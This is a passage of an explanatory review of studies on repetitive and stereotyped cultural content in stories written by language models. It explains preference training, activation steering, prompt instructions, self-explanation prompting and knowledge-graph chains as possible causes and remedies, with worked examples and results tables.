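The odds are the share of lighthouse stories divided by the share of all other stories. The number d measures how strongly raters favour lighthouse stories. In the usual model of preferences, raters choose a lighthouse story over another kind of story with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The setting β keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour.

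Suppose 4% of a model's stories have a lighthouse before this training, so the odds are 0.04 / 0.96 ≈ 0.042. For half of the stories to have one, the odds must rise to 1, which is 24 times as high. With β = 0.1, a common choice, this requires d = 0.1 × log 24 ≈ 0.32. Raters with that preference would choose the lighthouse story in only 58% of comparisons.

The raters might slightly prefer gentle stories with a clear ending, which happen to have lighthouses more often, without caring about the lighthouses themselves. The calculation shows that a mild preference could be enough, but nobody has measured whether raters had one. Researchers could check by counting how often the 11 words appear in the rejected answers, and by having OLMo write stories after each stage of its training.

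### What this implies for the shared plot

Hamilton and Mimno named no nationality in their prompts and counted words rather than events, so their results don't directly explain the small-town plot that Rettberg and Wigers found. But they do make it more plausible that post-training makes a model tend towards one kind of story, and that naming a nationality changes only some of the details. The bakers, fishermen and clockmakers would fit easily into the villages of the generated Norwegian stories.

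The story a model favours seems to depend on the request. Rettberg and Wigers report that American stories have no supernatural content and rarely contain "village" or "spirit", which are common in stories for other nationalities. Bhatt and colleagues studied children's stories, which repeat different phrases. They attribute templated localization to how models are trained, but they didn't test this. If post-training is responsible, a model that has only been pretrained should write more varied plots for the same nationalities.

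The pretraining and post-training explanations can both be true. Pretraining could be the source of details such as fjords and mango trees, while post-training could make models favour stories in which the village comes together at the end. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that companies use overlapping training text and post-training methods, so either explanation could also account for why different companies' models share so many associations.

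### Does safety training remove conflict?

Many stories in OLMo's post-training data, such as fan fiction about cartoons and video games, crude humour and adult content, are nothing like the lighthouse stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, and so fall back on the safest stories they have seen, but they leave this for others to test. The idea fits their finding that WildGuardMix, a dataset developers use for safety training, has the highest share of stories with the 11 words (22.8%), though it contains only 101 stories.

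Safety training could also explain why generated fiction is cheerful, if models learn to avoid violence and despair along with sexual content. But raters who enjoy happy endings would have the same effect. Safety training also doesn't remove all conflict, since GPT-4o mini wrote about soldiers with batons when Rettberg and Wigers asked for Palestinian stories. Researchers could separate the two causes by training two copies of a model on the same preferences and giving only one of them the safety data.

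### Naming a country makes the answers more alike

The effect of the prompt is easier to test, because researchers can change the prompt without retraining the model. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) gave models 24 short writing tasks, such as a dragon's diary entry or a story about a boy and his kite. They gave each task 30 times in each of five languages, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

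The answers were more alike when the prompt named a country. For Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368, and three other open models showed similar increases. GPT-4o's increase, from 0.317 to 0.324, was small enough to be due to chance. When GPT-4o judged which of two answers relied more on stereotypes, it chose the one whose prompt named a country far more often.

One likely reason the stories differ is that the country is the only personal detail in the prompt, so the model uses it throughout the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this effect of the identity cue, but they compared short prompts with slightly longer ones, so their results don't show that a longer prompt would remove the problem.

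### Steering a model without naming the country

Researchers can change a model's internal state while it writes instead of naming a country in the prompt. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Veselovsky and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without a country's name, and copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, copying them at layers between about 23 and 30 made the model choose answers that suited the country.

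The researchers then averaged the activations for many prompts with a country and subtracted the average for the same prompts without one. The result is a steering vector, v, which they added to the model's activations, h, as it wrote:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B with α = 2 at layer 25. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o judged an answer the more stereotyped of a pair.

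| Country | Similarity, no country | Similarity, country named | Similarity, steered | More stereotyped, country named | More stereotyped, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| France | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 19.2% | 26.7% |
| Russia | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| Turkey | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 22.2% | 10.3% |
| United States | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 | 40.3% | 15.6% |

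In all five cases, steered answers were more varied than answers to prompts that named the country. The evidence that steering reduces stereotypes is weaker. The paper gives margins of error of 6 to 10 percentage points for these figures, so only the reduction for the United States is clearly larger than chance would produce. The French answers became more stereotyped, though that difference could also be due to chance.

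Steering can also produce details from the wrong culture. When the researchers steered the model towards Turkey and asked for a traditional dance, it described the *dabke*, a dance from the Levant. For Bangladesh it described *Bharatanatyam*, from Tamil Nadu in India, and for Russia it gave a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. These are single examples, but they suggest that a vector may sometimes represent a region more than a country.

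### Building a country from features

Khanuja and colleagues developed a more detailed version for 22 countries. They collected 4,334 statements about life in these countries and recorded which features each statement activated in the model. They kept the features most informative about the country and averaged them for each country. To steer the model towards a country, they subtracted the average for all the other countries from that country's average.

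They explain the method with an invented example in which each number measures how strongly a country's statements activate a feature. The last column applies their formula to Japan.

| Feature | Japan | United States | United Kingdom | Steering towards Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4.67 | 0 | 0 | +4.67 |
| Baseball | 0 | 4.33 | 0 | −2.17 |
| Tea | 1.67 | 0 | 5.00 | −0.83 |

For tea, the calculation is 1.67 − (0 + 5.00)/2 = −0.83. Because tea's link to Britain is stronger, steering towards Japan would make the model write less about tea, even though people in Japan drink a lot of it. The actual method uses thousands of features, so its effects are less crude, but it still exaggerates whatever sets a country apart, as many stereotypes do.

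Khanuja and colleagues used two language models to judge answers to the same 24 writing tasks. For Gemma 2 9B, they compared steered answers with answers to prompts that named the country. The judges found the steered answers more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. They found the cultural details in the steered answers rarer in 53% and less rare in 17%. For faithfulness, steering had 19 wins and 3 losses for Thailand, but 5 wins and 11 losses for Egypt. Combining steering with the country's name gave 13 wins and 5 losses for Egypt.

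The way the researchers chose the steering strength probably inflates these results. For each country, they picked the lowest strength at which the steered answers scored higher for culture than answers to prompts that named the country. They seem to have used the same tasks for this choice and for the final comparison, which would favor steering.

The researchers didn't measure stereotyping, and some of their examples look more stereotyped after steering. For one example, they asked for a review of an imaginary gadget, with India as the target. Naming India in the prompt produced a tea machine and the greeting "Namaste, fellow chai lovers!" Steering produced a spiritual cooker with a turmeric aroma, and doing both produced a divine flute from the house of Krishna. The judges scored the flute higher for faithfulness than the tea machine.

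The kite stories for Egypt show something similar. When the prompt only names the country, a boy called Youssef has a kite from his grandfather. When the model is also steered, the boy is called Ka-Ra, lives in a village by the Nile, and has a kite with hieroglyphs and the god Horus on it. The steered story scored slightly higher for faithfulness and rarity, although it seems to take place in ancient Egypt. In both stories, and in one written with no country named, the kite is connected with the boy's father or grandfather. In these examples, steering changes the names, objects and settings much more than the situation. Khanuja and colleagues didn't test whether steering changes plots.

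### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

Most users can't alter a model's activations, but they can add an instruction to a prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues compared three versions of their story prompt: a neutral one with no instruction about fairness, an inclusive one that encouraged diverse characters, and one that told the model not to use stereotypes. The instruction against stereotypes reduced the number of associations between groups and traits, including the harmful ones, but the inclusive version did only about as well as the neutral one.

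Asking for diversity may not weaken these associations between traits, because the request is only about who appears in the story. A model could write about more immigrants and still make most of them poor. The instruction against stereotypes seems to change how models portray characters, at least in attributes such as job, income and education, but the researchers didn't compare plots.

The instruction may have worked only because the models left out details such as religion or income, which would make it less useful. It would help to know whether the stories still mentioned these details as often.

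Any such instruction also relies on the model to recognise a stereotype. The models underrated the harm of associations about immigration and overrated the harm of those about gender, so the instruction may work better for women than for immigrants.

### Feeding a model its own explanations

Another method has the model explain its own bias first. For *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), Dimgba, Oba and colleagues collected 5,400 very short stories about people at work. They used three models, 25 groups of occupations and three prompts, with 24 stories each time:

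- The plain prompt asked for stories in which each character has an ethnicity and a gender.
- The direct prompt also asked for an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders.
- For the third prompt, the researchers showed the model how unbalanced its plain stories were and asked it why. They then added its explanation to a request for balance.

The table shows the percentage of occupation groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

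| Model | Plain prompt | Direct prompt | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The explanations helped Claude, but the other two models did better with the direct prompt. The results for ethnicity were more favourable. Dimgba and colleagues aimed for a quarter each of African, Asian, European and Hispanic characters, and measured the distance from this target by

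TVD = ½ × (|o₁ − t₁| + |o₂ − t₂| + |o₃ − t₃| + |o₄ − t₄|)

where o is a group's actual share and t is its target share. If 24 stories have 10 Asian, 6 European, 4 African and 4 Hispanic characters, the distance is ½ × (4 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 24 ≈ 17%. In other words, 4 of the 24 characters would have to change. For GPT-4 Turbo, the distance fell from 23.5% with the plain prompt to 20.3% with explanations, which is less than one character in 24.

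With the prompt that included explanations, all three models also came closer to equal numbers of women and men within each ethnicity than with the direct prompt. But that prompt asked for balance "within each ethnicity", and the direct prompt didn't, so that phrase alone might have produced the improvement. A fairer test would use the same request in both prompts and also try an irrelevant explanation.

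The models' own explanations are also weak evidence about causes. Claude's explanation for the many White and Asian managers it generated was the influence of Western media and its training data. Llama's explanation was that it might have been trying to correct a historical imbalance. A model can't inspect its training data when it answers such a question, so it may just be generating a plausible reason.

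The method mainly changes who appears in the stories. It may also affect how characters are portrayed, since Claude's typical words for Asian characters changed from "explained" and "patient" to "implemented" and "led". The researchers didn't test whether this change was larger than expected by chance. Most of the stories are one to three sentences long, so they have little plot to compare.

### Giving a model a chain of events

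Tonga and colleagues tried to supply cultural knowledge in a form that suits a story. They had GPT-4o write statements of the form "if someone does this, then that follows", and linked them into chains. For instance, a chain about an Indonesian wedding might lead from the proposal to the ceremony. Together, the chains form a knowledge graph.

Three smaller models then wrote stories about 25 everyday subjects in China, Indonesia and Egypt. They wrote each story with no help, with five separate facts from Mango, an existing collection, or with one chain from the graph. Two people per country rated the stories from 1 to 10. The table shows the average cultural relevance ratings across the three models for stories in English.

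| Country | No help | Five separate facts | One chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Indonesia | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Egypt | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

On average, a chain raised the rating by 1.1 points, while the separate facts raised it by only 0.2. A chain also raised coherence ratings by about 0.6 points. The order of events may have helped, but the chains and facts also came from different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

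This remedy affects the plot more directly than the others, because a chain is already a sequence of events. But Tonga and colleagues measured neither plot variety nor stereotyping in the stories. If every story about an Indonesian wedding followed the same chain, each could be more Indonesian while the set became more repetitive. The chains also come from GPT-4o, so the smaller models can reproduce its portrayal of a culture. Using a different chain for each story and having local people write some of the chains would address both problems.

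### More detail, a higher temperature or local literature

Users could also write longer prompts. A request that specifies a flat in Nairobi, a mother who repairs phones and a quarrel about money leaves the model fewer chances to add a village and a festival. Hamilton and Mimno mention that more complex prompts led to similar repetition, but they give no figures. Ochieng and colleagues collected stories about diabetes using long, detailed prompts, but they had no short prompts for comparison. A good test would add details gradually and measure variety only in the parts of the story that the prompt leaves open, because variety elsewhere could come from the user's details.

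Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common, but it doesn't change which word is most likely. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at T = 1 the next word has a 90% chance of being "village" and a 10% chance of being "city". At T = 1.5, the chances would be 81% and 19%, so more stories would take place in cities, but most would still take place in villages. Temperature made little difference to tone in the descriptions of nationalities that Zhu and colleagues collected.

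Training a model further on fiction by a country's own authors would address the first suspected cause, text written by outsiders. It might teach the model less about facts than about how those authors use them. The quiz in *TALES* showed that models can correctly answer questions about many of the customs they get wrong in stories, but they may not have learned how rarely a Kenyan author stops to explain a Kenyan meal. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on Kenyan fiction and another on the same amount of Norwegian fiction, then asking both for Kenyan stories. If Kenyan readers found both equally improved, the benefit would come from good fiction in general rather than local knowledge.
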